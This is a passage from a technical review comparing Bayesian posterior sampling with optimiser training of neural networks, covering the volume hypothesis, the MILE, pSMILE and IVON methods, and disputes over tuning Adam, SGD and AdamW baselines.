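That conclusion explains why networks generalise at all, but whether sampling generalises better than optimisation depends on differences of a few percentage points, which a logarithmic scale compresses. Suppose one method misclassifies each of 100 test images with probability 1%, another with probability 2%, and errors on different images are independent. The first method gives the function with no errors a probability of 0.366, and the second gives it 0.133. For any particular function with one, two or three errors, the probabilities also differ by less than a factor of three. The methods would look almost identical on a plot spanning many orders of magnitude, even though the second makes twice as many errors on average. RMSprop and Adam differ by about this much in the table above.

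The number of matching functions also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Mingard and colleagues found that the networks misclassify different MNIST images almost independently, so one can predict a function's probability by multiplying the probabilities for the separate images. A few hard images cause most of the errors. If two methods misclassify each of those images equally often, they will also agree on the probabilities of hundreds of functions. Any reasonable classifier is more likely to misclassify an ambiguous digit, so some of this agreement would probably appear between methods that have little else in common.

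This comparison has to use small test sets, because doubling the test set makes each function so much rarer that the number of runs needed is roughly squared. But 100 images, of which one or two are hard, are too few to detect small differences in accuracy. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, SGD and the Gaussian process both arrived at the same function more than 99% of the time.

Another doubt is that the Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network. Valle Pérez and colleagues found excellent agreement with real networks of 784 units per layer, but they compared the prior on ten images, not a posterior given 10,000. Expectation propagation also adds error. Its raw probabilities were too low, so Mingard and colleagues rescaled them to sum to one. The scaling factor was 3.59 for the fully connected network on MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the film reviews. The film-review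 result with cross-entropy loss therefore supports a match only in relative probabilities.

One of their tests avoids both approximations. They drew $10^{10}$ sets of random weights for the small Boolean network and kept those that fitted 32 training inputs. How often SGD found each function again correlated with the function's posterior probability, but with cross-entropy loss SGD found the most likely functions about twice as often as posterior sampling did. A factor of two is tiny on their scale, but it would matter a great deal for accuracy if it raised the probability of the correct function from 0.3 to 0.6.

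### Drawing random weights until they fit

Chiang and colleagues (2023) applied the same trial-and-error method, which they call Guess and Check, to image classifiers. They found that, among networks with similar normalised loss, randomly sampled ones had about the same test error as those trained with SGD. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that weights which generalise well fill much more of the low-loss region than weights which generalise badly. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, note that the hypothesis makes similar predictions to the Bayesian-sampling view, because networks usually start from uniform or Gaussian weights.

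Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that result to an initialisation that handicapped SGD. They collected 2,000 small convolutional networks by random sampling and 2,000 by SGD, all of which correctly classified 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, the average test accuracy was 82.8% for the random networks and 83.6% for SGD. With a standard initialisation, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, while that of the random networks did not change.

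Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network does not change its predicted labels, so the scale of the weights makes no difference to Guess and Check. It does affect SGD, because large starting weights produce large outputs, which leave the loss and gradients close to zero once the network classifies the training images correctly. Training then nearly stops, with the decision boundary still near some of the images.

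This is strong evidence that SGD can add a useful bias of its own, but only for very small training sets, because Guess and Check soon becomes impractical as the set grows. Random labelling matches 16 binary labels about once in 65,536 tries, and 32 labels about once in four billion.

Theory gives a reason to expect random networks that fit the training data to generalise better as the data grows. Suppose random weights implement the true function with probability $p$. Drawing random networks until one fits the data then takes at most about $1/p$ tries on average, so the procedure in effect chooses from a list of at most about $1/p$ functions. Standard learning theory bounds the error of such a choice at roughly $\ln(1/p)/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. If $p=10^{-20}$, the bound is about 0.5% for 10,000 examples, but for 16 it exceeds 100% and is useless. *How Uniform Random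 Weights Induce Non-Uniform Bias* (Buzaglo and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of argument to show that typical networks that fit the data generalise when a narrower network supplied the labels. A wide network can imitate a narrow one in many ways, which makes $p$ comparatively large.

### More data

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found a way to study larger training sets without guessing. They used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, and estimated the number $g(A,Q)$ of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, takes a random walk through the weights and accepts a move with probability

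$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right),$$

where the primes mark the proposed setting. The algorithm starts with equal guesses for $g$ and raises the current guess at each visit, which pushes the walk towards rarer combinations. When it visits all combinations about equally often, the guesses are close to the true relative counts. The peak of $g$ at perfect training accuracy is the test accuracy of a typical random network that fits the data.

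The table shows test accuracies for their smallest network, which had one convolutional layer and a hidden layer of 64 units. Both optimised versions used Adam.

| Dataset | Training images | Random | Full-batch training | Minibatch training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
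| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows, which would reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with evidence for the volume hypothesis from larger datasets. The advantage does shrink in percentage points, but such a gap tends to narrow as both methods approach 100% accuracy. The ratio of their errors rose on MNIST and fell on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the full-batch one with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600, while on Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. It is therefore less certain that the two methods converge, and the optimiser was still ahead in every comparison at 600 images.

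Full-batch training beat minibatch training in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset, network and training-set size, so minibatch noise doesn't explain the optimiser's advantage in these networks.

Mingard and colleagues' results fit the same trend with larger training sets. With 1,000 MNIST images, only about 40% of Adagrad's runs ended at functions that the Gaussian process also found. The match was much closer with 5,000 and 10,000 images.

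Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, went further and reported that the typical network with low training loss usually matched or outperformed networks trained with SGD. On four tasks, they used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. Their finding is some of the most direct support for Smith and Le's claim that one posterior draw can outperform one optimum.

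### Width and depth

Wider networks tend to favour the optimiser. Peleg and Hein found that widening a network improved SGD's test accuracy but left random networks mostly unaffected. Yang and colleagues found that typical networks had a larger advantage when they were narrow, and in one of their examples the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough. When Pakman and colleagues doubled the width of the hidden layer, using 600 training images, minibatch training gained 5.6 points on MNIST and 4.1 on Fashion-MNIST, while random networks gained 2.1 and 0.8. Full-batch training on MNIST was an exception, gaining only half a point.

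Depth has less consistent effects. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, extra layers hurt generalisation in both SGD-trained and random networks, so they attribute the harm to the architecture. Pakman and colleagues saw mixed results. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) used a small network to separate points on spirals. Typical networks that fit the training data there had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth.

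*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, where the model is a product of weight matrices with or without a nonlinearity. It proves that the volume hypothesis fails in this setting when the network is wide compared with its depth, and holds when it is deep compared with its width.

Mingard and colleagues' infinitely wide Gaussian process did generalise well, probably because the problem was different. In a very wide linear factorisation with random weights, the entries of the product are almost independent, so fitting some of them gives almost no information about the rest. A Gaussian process for images gives similar outputs for similar images, so the training labels help predict the test labels even at infinite width.

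### What a near-match implies for averaging

If an optimiser sampled the posterior exactly, each network it trained would be a posterior draw, with the same expected error as any other draw. A deep ensemble would then be a posterior average, so training several networks from different starts would give the full Bayesian gain.

In the MNIST experiment, the most probable function made one error on the 100 test images. If errors on different images are independent, that function also gives each image its majority label, so a vote over many draws would reduce the error from 1.61%, the average for a single draw, to 1%. A vote over SGD networks would do equally well if their most common function is the same. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, a vote would barely reduce the error because nearly every network gave the same labels.

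Izmailov and colleagues' HMC results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this view, since a deep ensemble achieved most of the posterior average's improvement over a single SGD network. They are not a direct test of it, because HMC sampled the posterior at $T=1$ rather than the posterior restricted to networks with zero training error.

With few training examples, SGD clearly beats random networks that fit the training data, so the functions it finds no longer match those the posterior favours. This goes against Bushnaq's expectation that SGD should do no better than Bayesian updating, but only when single networks are compared. The 82.8% in Peleg and Hein's experiment is the average accuracy of 2,000 random networks scored one at a time. If those networks make different mistakes, their combined prediction could be much more accurate.

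## Practical samplers and variational methods on modern networks

The HMC runs on CIFAR-10 needed far too much computation to be a practical way to train a good network. Some methods that need less computation train several networks with an optimiser and then run a short sampling chain from each. Others change the optimiser so that it learns a distribution over the weights during training. On ResNets and transformers, the samplers usually improve test log-likelihood but have little effect on accuracy.

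### Microcanonical Langevin ensembles

In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) first train a deep ensemble, then start a chain at each trained network and average the predictions of all the draws. With this method, called MILE, the chains avoid a long search for weights that fit the data.

The chains use dynamics in which the weights always move at the same speed and the gradient only turns them. If the unit vector $u$ is the direction of travel, then

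$$d\theta=u\,dt,\qquad du=(I-uu^\top)\Bigl(-\frac{\nabla U(\theta)}{d-1}\,dt+\eta\,dW\Bigr),$$

where $W$ is random noise of strength $\eta$ and $d$ is the number of weights. The factor $I-uu^\top$ removes any push along the direction of travel, so $u$ keeps its length.

To see why this samples the posterior, suppose the weights already have the posterior density $p$ and every direction $u$ is equally likely. Movement changes the density of points travelling in direction $u$ at the rate $-u\cdot\nabla p$. Turning concentrates the directions towards higher $p$, which changes the same density at the rate $+u\cdot\nabla p$. The factor $1/(d-1)$ makes the two rates cancel. Noise of equal strength in all directions keeps the directions evenly spread, so $\eta$ can have any size, even zero. SGLD, by contrast, needs noise of exactly the right variance.

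MILE has no accept-or-reject test. Instead, it adjusts the step size until the energy, which exact dynamics would conserve, varies only a little. Each chain takes 50,000 warm-up steps and then 10,000 sampling steps, of which 100 or 1,000 are kept as draws. Each step needs two full-data gradients, so a chain makes 120,000 passes through the data. Each of Izmailov and colleagues' HMC chains made about 20 million passes.

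MILE had a higher log-likelihood and a lower prediction error than the deep ensemble on each of six small regression datasets. The networks had two hidden layers of 16 units. On the airfoil noise dataset, the root-mean-square error fell from 0.309 to 0.206. Training and sampling together took two to five times as long as training alone. A version that used NUTS, a self-tuning form of HMC, took up to nine times as long to sample and had a lower log-likelihood on all six datasets.

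The next table gives accuracy and test log-likelihood for some of the classification tasks. The first two columns of results are averages over single networks and single chains.

| Data and network | Weights | One network | One chain | Deep ensemble | MILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 7,452 | 91.6%, −0.299 | 93.9%, −0.209 | 95.6%, −0.179 | 97.0%, −0.129 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 7,452 | 74.2%, −0.725 | 76.7%, −0.684 | 86.3%, −0.486 | 88.5%, −0.430 |
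| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 61,706 | 89.0%, −0.361 | 91.9%, −0.225 | 91.8%, −0.227 | 92.5%, −0.216 |
| IMDB, attention | 68,448 | 71.5%, −0.550 | 71.4%, −0.546 | 71.8%, −0.544 | 71.7%, −0.544 |
| IMDB, attention with pretrained embeddings | 55,778 | 77.9%, −0.591 | 75.4%, −0.583 | 78.1%, −0.562 | 78.2%, −0.481 |

MILE was 0.7 to 2.2 points more accurate than the deep ensemble on images, but no more accurate on the film reviews. All these networks are tiny. MILE's 3.0% error on MNIST is nearly twice the 1.59% that Li and colleagues got from one fully connected network with many more weights, trained with RMSprop.

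The pooled draws also probably do not represent the whole posterior. The chains are short and mostly stay near their starting points, yet MILE gives each chain equal weight. Suppose two basins have the same volume but their average training losses differ by 0.001. With 50,000 examples, $U$ differs by 50, so the exact posterior makes the lower-loss basin about $5\times10^{21}$ times as probable as the other. MILE gives each basin a weight of one half, as a deep ensemble would.

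Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, found a case in which weighting chains equally made predictions worse. They simulated regression tasks from a known prior and compared the average of 24 MILE chains with a transformer trained on many such tasks. The two predicted almost equally well overall. But when the labels had little noise and the training sets were largest, MILE's mixture of chains was too spread out and the transformer did better.

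### A minibatch version

Full-data gradients require too much computation on large datasets. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, use minibatch gradients instead and add no further noise, because minibatch gradients are already noisy. The sampler moves at constant speed, which keeps the weights from settling at a minimum.

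Minibatch noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, which disrupts the cancellation described above. Sommer and colleagues prove that the chain then converges to the wrong distribution. To reduce this error, they rescale each weight by a running estimate of its gradient's standard deviation. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with correlated noise, rescaling lowered a measure of squared bias from 0.502 to 0.055, compared with 0.189 for SGLD. Some bias remains because the method ignores correlations between weights and treats the scaling as constant.

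On large networks, pSMILE needed a further safeguard. It tracks the typical energy error and rejects any step whose error falls in roughly the top 2%. When Sommer and colleagues removed this rule from the version without rescaling, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 10%, the same as guessing. The rule prevents such failures but, unlike the acceptance test in HMC, does not guarantee that the samples come from the right distribution.

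Minibatches also make sampling somewhat less accurate. On the airfoil data, MILE had a log-likelihood of 0.665, while a simpler version of pSMILE reached 0.438 with the same number of steps and 0.633 with the same number of passes through the data. On a dataset about the energy use of buildings, the simpler version was still clearly below MILE with equal passes (2.018 against 2.204), although Sommer and colleagues say that equal passes close the gap entirely.

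### The position paper's table

Sommer and Rügamer gather results from larger networks in their May 2026 position paper to show that sampling matches or beats optimisation at scale.

| Network and task | Measure | Optimised baseline | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11.2 million weights, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 0.90 (deep ensemble) | 0.91 |
| | Log-likelihood | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer, 22 million weights, Imagenette | Accuracy | 0.77 (deep ensemble) | 0.77 |
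| | Log-likelihood | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| Convolutional network, 73 million weights, CIFAR-10 | NLL | 0.56 (weight averaging) | 0.31 |
| | Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3, 218 million of 8 billion weights | Detecting unfamiliar text | 0.80 (SGD) | 0.95 |
| | Loss on English | 4.20 | 4.40 |

The ResNet-18 and vision transformer results come from the pSMILE study, which also tested two older samplers. Imagenette is a small set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

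| Method | ResNet-18 accuracy | ResNet-18 log-likelihood | Transformer accuracy | Transformer log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 89.95% | −0.303 | 76.88% | −0.986 |
| cSGLD | 91.40% | −0.258 | 76.38% | −0.782 |
| SGHMC | 91.04% | −0.291 | 75.78% | −0.784 |
| pSMILE | 91.35% | −0.260 | 77.32% | −0.771 |

On the ResNet, Zhang and colleagues' 2019 cyclical sampler (cSGLD) did as well as pSMILE, so the result supports sampling in general more than it supports the new dynamics. The position paper's table leaves out cSGLD.

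The deep ensemble averaged eight networks, while pSMILE averaged 800 draws from eight chains. Sampling took about 10% longer than the original training, so the total time roughly doubled. Each chain also continues to train its network, but the study did not compare pSMILE with networks that an optimiser had trained for equally long and saved along the way. The ensemble's members were weak, averaging 85.4% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' single ResNet-18, trained with SGD, reached 94.8%, well above every average in the table.

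The vision transformer is the clearest case of log-likelihood improving without a similar gain in accuracy. All three samplers improved the log-likelihood by about 0.2, but two of them lowered accuracy and pSMILE raised it by only 0.4 points. The samplers mainly made the predictions less overconfident. Dividing a trained network's outputs by a constant chosen on validation data can often do the same with much less computation, but Sommer and colleagues report no such baseline. Their pSMILE result also comes from the best of four step sizes. A step a third smaller gave a log-likelihood of −0.893, and one a third larger gave −1.059, which is worse than the deep ensemble.

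For the 73-million-weight network, Sommer and Rügamer cite *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin et al., 2025). Their listed baseline is stochastic weight averaging, which combines weights from late in a training run into one network. Because that baseline uses only one network, averaging predictions could explain much of the gain. An NLL of 0.56 is also poor for CIFAR-10, since a single ResNet-18 in the pSMILE study reached 0.44 with less than a sixth of the weights.

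### Language models

Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) report the Llama 3 result in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*. They fine-tuned the last attention layer of the 8-billion-weight model on science textbooks, once with SGD and once with ten parallel SGHMC chains. They then had the models complete the same 100 scientific statements in English and Samoan, and tested whether a model's uncertainty could be used to tell the two languages apart.

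An average over $S$ networks offers two measures of uncertainty. Writing $H$ for entropy, the total uncertainty is $H(\bar p)$, and the epistemic uncertainty is the part due to disagreement:

$$H(\bar p)-\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}H(p_s).$$

If two networks both give the same two words a probability of 0.5 each, the total uncertainty is 0.69 nats and the epistemic part is zero. If each network is certain of a different word, the total and the epistemic part are both 0.69 nats.

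The 0.95 and 0.80 in the position paper's table are probabilities that a random Samoan statement gets a higher uncertainty than a random English one, but they use different measures of uncertainty. The 0.95 is for the chains' epistemic uncertainty, while the 0.80 is for the total uncertainty of one SGD network, which has no epistemic part to compute. The chains scored 0.90 on total uncertainty. A deep ensemble would also have an epistemic score, but Duffield and colleagues did not test one. Draws from a single chain had an epistemic score of 0.17, so they usually disagreed more about the English statements. Duffield and colleagues suspect that this chain stayed in one mode. If so, the separate starts would be essential to the result.

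The sampler had a higher loss than SGD on English, but the difference is uncertain. SGD's loss of 4.20 had a standard deviation of 0.14 over four runs, and the sampler's 4.40 came from one ensemble. On Samoan the losses were nearly equal, at 9.87 for SGD and 9.83 for the sampler.

Duffield and colleagues provide better evidence about the effect of the noise itself, from a test on IMDB reviews. They used the same kind of CNN-LSTM as Wenzel and colleagues, with 2.7 million weights, and averaged the predictions of the final networks from 15 SGHMC chains. At $T=0$ this is an ordinary deep ensemble. They found at most a very mild cold posterior effect, and report that lowering the temperature made predictions worse. The noise therefore seems to have improved predictions for a fixed number of networks, though only on one small task.

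Sommer and colleagues also tried language modelling in the pSMILE study. They trained a 10.8-million-weight transformer to predict a modern English version of Shakespeare one character at a time. Perplexity, the exponential of the NLL per character, was about 5.07 for one network and 4.45 for a deep ensemble of four. Four SGHMC chains lowered it to 4.26 and four pSMILE chains to 4.30, with each sampler at its best step size. Accuracy rose from about 54.5% for the ensemble to 55.6% for either sampler. SGHMC had slightly lower perplexity when well tuned, but at ten times its best step size its perplexity jumped to 10.9, while pSMILE's was 4.45. Sampling took 2.6 times as long as the original training.

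In Sommer and Rügamer's small regression test on the airfoil data, one chain matched 35 optimised networks, but single chains compared less well on these larger networks. On the Shakespeare task, the best single chain had a perplexity of 4.72 and did worse than four optimised networks. On CIFAR-10, one pSMILE chain had a log-likelihood of −0.355 and did worse than eight. On larger models, exploring around one solution seems to be much less useful relative to training another network.

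### IVON, an optimiser that learns a Gaussian

IVON, short for improved variational online Newton, costs about as much to run as Adam. It learns a mean $m_i$ and a variance $s_i^2$ for every weight, treating the weights as independent, and minimises

$$\mathbb E_Q[\hat L(\theta)]+\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $Q$ is the learned Gaussian, $\pi$ the prior and $\beta$ an effective sample size. With $\beta=n$, this is the usual variational objective divided by $n$. If the loss is quadratic with curvature $h_i$ and the prior variance is $\sigma^2$, the best variance is

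$$s_i^2=\frac{1}{\beta(h_i+\delta)},\qquad \delta=\frac{1}{\beta\sigma^2}.$$

At each step IVON draws weights $\theta=m+s\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ standard Gaussian, and computes the minibatch gradient $g$ there. It estimates the curvature as $g(\theta-m)/s^2$. With one weight and a quadratic loss centred on $\theta^*$, the gradient is $h(\theta-\theta^*)$, and this estimate averages exactly $h$. IVON keeps moving averages $\bar g$ and $\bar h$, then updates the mean by

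$$m\leftarrow m-\alpha\,\frac{\bar g+\delta m}{\bar h+\delta}.$$

This closely resembles Adam, except that Adam divides by the root of the average squared gradient and IVON divides by an estimate of the curvature. For a quadratic loss, the noise also penalises sharp minima, because the expected loss under $Q$ is the loss at $m$ plus $\tfrac12\sum_i h_is_i^2$. A user can predict with $m$ alone, which requires running only one network, or average the predictions over draws from $Q$.

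In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen et al. (2024) used IVON to train large networks from scratch. They report that a 773-million-weight GPT-2 reached a validation perplexity 0.4 lower with IVON than with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with IVON was about two percentage points more accurate than with AdamW, and better calibrated. The GPT-2 result is stronger evidence for IVON, because practitioners usually train ResNets with SGD and AdamW is a weak baseline for them.

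Later tests have been less favourable to IVON, which was among the least accurate methods in the comparison by Cheng and colleagues. In the pSMILE study, IVON raised the accuracy of a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 85.4% to 87.4%, but its log-likelihood was −1.62, against −0.44 for the ordinary network. If all of IVON's loss came from the images it misclassified, its average loss on those images would be almost 13, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of about three in a million. Such an extreme value suggests that the run was badly configured. Sommer and colleagues used recommended settings for IVON, but searched over five or six orders of magnitude for the samplers' step sizes.

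### A large test on tables

In October 2026, Hülskamp and colleagues compared deep ensembles, IVON and sampling on TabICLv2, a transformer for tabular data. After pretraining on synthetic tables, the model takes labelled rows as input and predicts the labels of further rows in one pass. They pretrained versions with about 1.5 to 9 million weights and tested them on 30 real classification datasets.

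The table gives each method's percentage gain in log-likelihood over a different baseline. For deep ensembles (eight networks, or four at the largest size), the baseline is their average member. For IVON's average of 64 draws, it is IVON's own mean, and for pSMILE, it is the deep ensemble that pSMILE started from.

| Network size | Labelled rows | Deep ensemble | IVON draws | pSMILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
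| Tiny | 1,000 | +3.10 | +2.48 | +0.27 |
| Small | 1,000 | +2.89 | +0.65 | +0.37 |
| Medium | 1,000 | +2.67 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
| Large | 1,000 | +1.69 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| Tiny | 10,000 | +2.65 | −0.24 | +0.35 |
| Small | 10,000 | +2.56 | −0.04 | +0.42 |
| Medium | 10,000 | +2.82 | −0.14 | +0.08 |
| Large | 10,000 | +1.81 | −0.06 | +0.32 |

With 1,000 rows, averaging IVON's draws helped at every network size, but the gain shrank quickly as the networks grew. With 10,000 rows, about ten times more than in pretraining, averaging did not help at any size. This comparison does not show whether IVON's mean was better or worse than a network trained with AdamW.

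Deep ensembles provided most of the gain. Sampling around each member added at most 0.42%, and an adaptive form of SGHMC gave no reliable improvement despite an extensive search for good settings. The samplers ran at $T=0.01$ and kept only ten draws per chain, so the study provides little evidence about the posterior at $T=1$. It is more useful for estimating what a practitioner would gain by adding a short sampling run to an ensemble.

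Hülskamp and colleagues also trained eight full-size networks of 27.5 million weights, each for 27.5% of the official model's training steps. Together, the eight networks had an Elo rating of 1552 on a public benchmark, close to the official model's 1575.

### The case for sampling and the objections

Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling is about to replace optimisation-based Bayesian inference, such as variational inference and the Laplace approximation. They still use optimisers to train the networks from which their chains start. They say that sampling from a good starting point takes about as long as the training before it. This is true of the ResNet-18 but less so of the Shakespeare model, where sampling took 2.6 times as long as training.

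They also defend leaving out the accept-or-reject test. In high dimensions the test rejects nearly every move unless the steps are tiny, and they expect the resulting shortage of useful draws to do more harm than the error from finite steps. They concede that nobody can guarantee convergence with a realistic amount of compute, and require only that sampling approximate the posterior better than competing methods do.

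Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that extra units make posteriors easier to handle. Their simplest example is a linear network that multiplies its input by $\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_{1,m}w_{2,m}$. If the data fix this sum at $b$, the two weights of any one unit have a covariance of $b/M$. With a single unit, the data tie the two weights tightly together, but with 100 units each pair is nearly free to follow the prior. This helps explain why simple Gaussian priors can be workable for sampling, but it does not establish that they give good predictions.

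The computation and storage needed for prediction are a harder problem, as Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge. They estimate that predicting with a modern sampled network can take up to 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary one, even when the work is spread over ten processor cores. The 800 ResNet-18 draws need 100 times as many network evaluations as the eight-member ensemble. At four bytes per weight, they also take up about 36 gigabytes, compared with 0.36 for the ensemble. Sommer and Rügamer recommend storing the draws and distilling them into a smaller set, but distillation can lose the benefit of sampling, as it did for Li and colleagues' wider networks on MNIST.

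For the largest models, they reply that an organisation able to train GPT-5 could also afford to store several copies of it. They accept that sampling billions of weights is infeasible for most practitioners, and suggest sampling only a small part of a pretrained model, as Duffield and colleagues did. They think it is unclear how useful epistemic uncertainty is in open-ended text generation, and see more promise where a language model acts as a classifier, for example in medical triage.

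The largest network sampled in full in their table has 73 million weights. IVON has been used on a larger network, the 773-million-weight GPT-2, but it fits one Gaussian to approximate the posterior instead of sampling from it. Duffield and colleagues sampled the last attention layer of Llama 3 after the model had undergone ordinary pretraining.

Samplers may also add less when networks are pretrained on very large datasets. The noise added in each SGD update has a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so going from 50,000 images to a trillion words of text would make it about 4,500 times smaller at the same learning rate. Duffield and colleagues note that this makes an ordinary deep ensemble close to their parallel sampler on large datasets. Fine-tuning on a small dataset gives the noise more influence.

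## Tuning the optimiser baselines

In the CIFAR-10 comparisons described so far, single optimised networks scored from 83% to 95%, while no sampler beat a deep ensemble by more than about 1.5 points. Architecture and augmentation explain much of that range. But a badly chosen learning rate or weight decay can also lower an optimised network's accuracy by more than a sampler's whole lead. These settings, chosen before training, are called hyperparameters. Researchers who compare optimisers have argued about them for years, and their dispute shows how easily tuning can reverse a ranking.

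### Do adaptive optimisers generalise worse?

In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) compared SGD (with and without momentum) to the adaptive methods Adagrad, RMSprop and Adam. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a character-level language model on *War and Peace*, and two parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of sentences. For each optimiser they tried at least five step sizes, adding more if the best was at the edge of the grid, and several schedules for lowering the step size during training. They left all other settings at their defaults and ran each experiment from five random starts.

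SGD had the best result on all four tasks. On CIFAR-10 its test error was 7.65%, against 9.60% for RMSprop, the best adaptive method. Most of the other gaps were smaller. RMSprop came close to SGD on *War and Peace*. On one parser, SGD scored 91.24 and Adam 91.11 on F1, which measures how accurately the parser identifies phrases. On the other parser, Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst score on held-out sentences.

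Wilson and colleagues conclude that adaptive methods generalise worse than SGD even when they match or beat it on training loss. Their parsing experiments support this, but their CIFAR-10 experiment does not, because SGD also ended with better results on the training images. The CIFAR-10 gap, the largest in the study, may therefore come partly from poor optimisation.

They also constructed a problem on which adaptive methods fail on new examples. Each example's first feature is its label $y$, which is 1 or −1. Two more features always equal 1, and the rest are unique to that example. If most training labels are positive, the adaptive methods give the first three features the same weight $\tau>0$. A new example then scores $\tau(y+2)$, which is positive for either label, so every new example is classified as positive. SGD instead finds the solution with the smallest weights. With 60 positive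 and 40 negative training examples, that solution has a weight of 0.97 on the label and 0.01 on each constant feature, and it classifies every new example correctly.

### Adam can imitate SGD

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, object that this analysis ignores $\epsilon$, the constant in the denominator of Adam's update. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than the gradients, the denominator is nearly the same for every weight, and Adam stops being adaptive. Apart from the correction for early steps, it then matches SGD with momentum $\beta_1$ and learning rate $\ell$ if

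$$\alpha=\frac{\epsilon\,\ell}{1-\beta_1}.$$

For $\epsilon=1{,}000$, $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\ell=0.1$, Adam's step size $\alpha$ has to be 1,000, a million times the usual default. A search near the default would miss this setting. But with a wide enough search, Adam can't do worse than momentum SGD on the measure used for tuning, because the search includes momentum SGD.

Choi and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 test with Wilson and colleagues' code. With the original tuning grid, RMSprop and Adam again did worse. When a random search also covered momentum and $\epsilon$, SGD, momentum SGD, RMSprop and Adam all reached nearly the same test error. Each optimiser had 24 preliminary trials and 16 final ones.

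This result supports adaptive steps less than it appears to, because the final search varied Adam's $\epsilon$ from $10^6$ to $10^{10}$, where Adam is effectively momentum SGD. A second experiment is better evidence because Adam remained adaptive. In their own training setup, Choi and colleagues kept the original values of $\epsilon$ and momentum and tuned only the learning rate and its schedule. The optimisers' test errors were again equal within the error bars. Wilson and colleagues' ranking on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to reflect their tuning more than any general weakness of Adam.

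Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in problems from *DeepOBS* (Schneider, Balles and Hennig, 2019), a suite for testing optimisers. When they tuned only a constant learning rate, Adam did worse than momentum SGD on a CIFAR-100 network, but it did better when they tuned all the hyperparameters. Across four other tasks, the best values of $\epsilon$ spanned ten orders of magnitude. The choice of optimiser made little difference for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, but on a transformer language model Adam needed 60% as many steps as momentum SGD to reach a target loss.

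### AdamW and the prior

Weight decay matters particularly when comparing an optimiser with a sampler, because it determines whether both methods use the same posterior. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda'}{2}|\theta|^2$ to the loss adds $\lambda'\theta$ to the gradient. SGD then shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step. Adam divides each weight's whole gradient, including the penalty term, by $\sqrt{v_i}$, the typical size of that weight's gradients. With $\alpha=0.001$ and $\lambda'=0.0001$, a weight with gradients of about 0.001 shrinks by a fraction 0.0001 per step, while one with gradients of about 0.01 shrinks by a tenth of that.

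Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed AdamW, which applies the decay outside the division. Leaving out momentum and $\epsilon$, the update for weight $i$ is

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\alpha\,\frac{g_i}{\sqrt{v_i}}-\lambda\theta_i .$$

AdamW shrinks all weights at the same rate $\lambda$. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the test error of a 26-layer ResNet by about 15% relative to Adam with an $L_2$ penalty. AdamW also generalised better at similar training loss, so faster optimisation alone does not explain the gain. In a search over learning rates and penalties, Adam gained nothing from the $L_2$ penalty, while AdamW performed about as well as SGD. Poor regularisation may explain part of Adam's reputation for generalising badly.

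AdamW does not, however, generally minimise the posterior energy $U$. At a minimum of $U/n$ with a Gaussian prior of variance $\sigma^2$, the average gradient of the training loss, $\bar g_i$, satisfies $\bar g_i+\theta_i/(n\sigma^2)=0$. Adam with an ordinary penalty has the same balance point if $\lambda'=1/(n\sigma^2)$. AdamW comes to rest where

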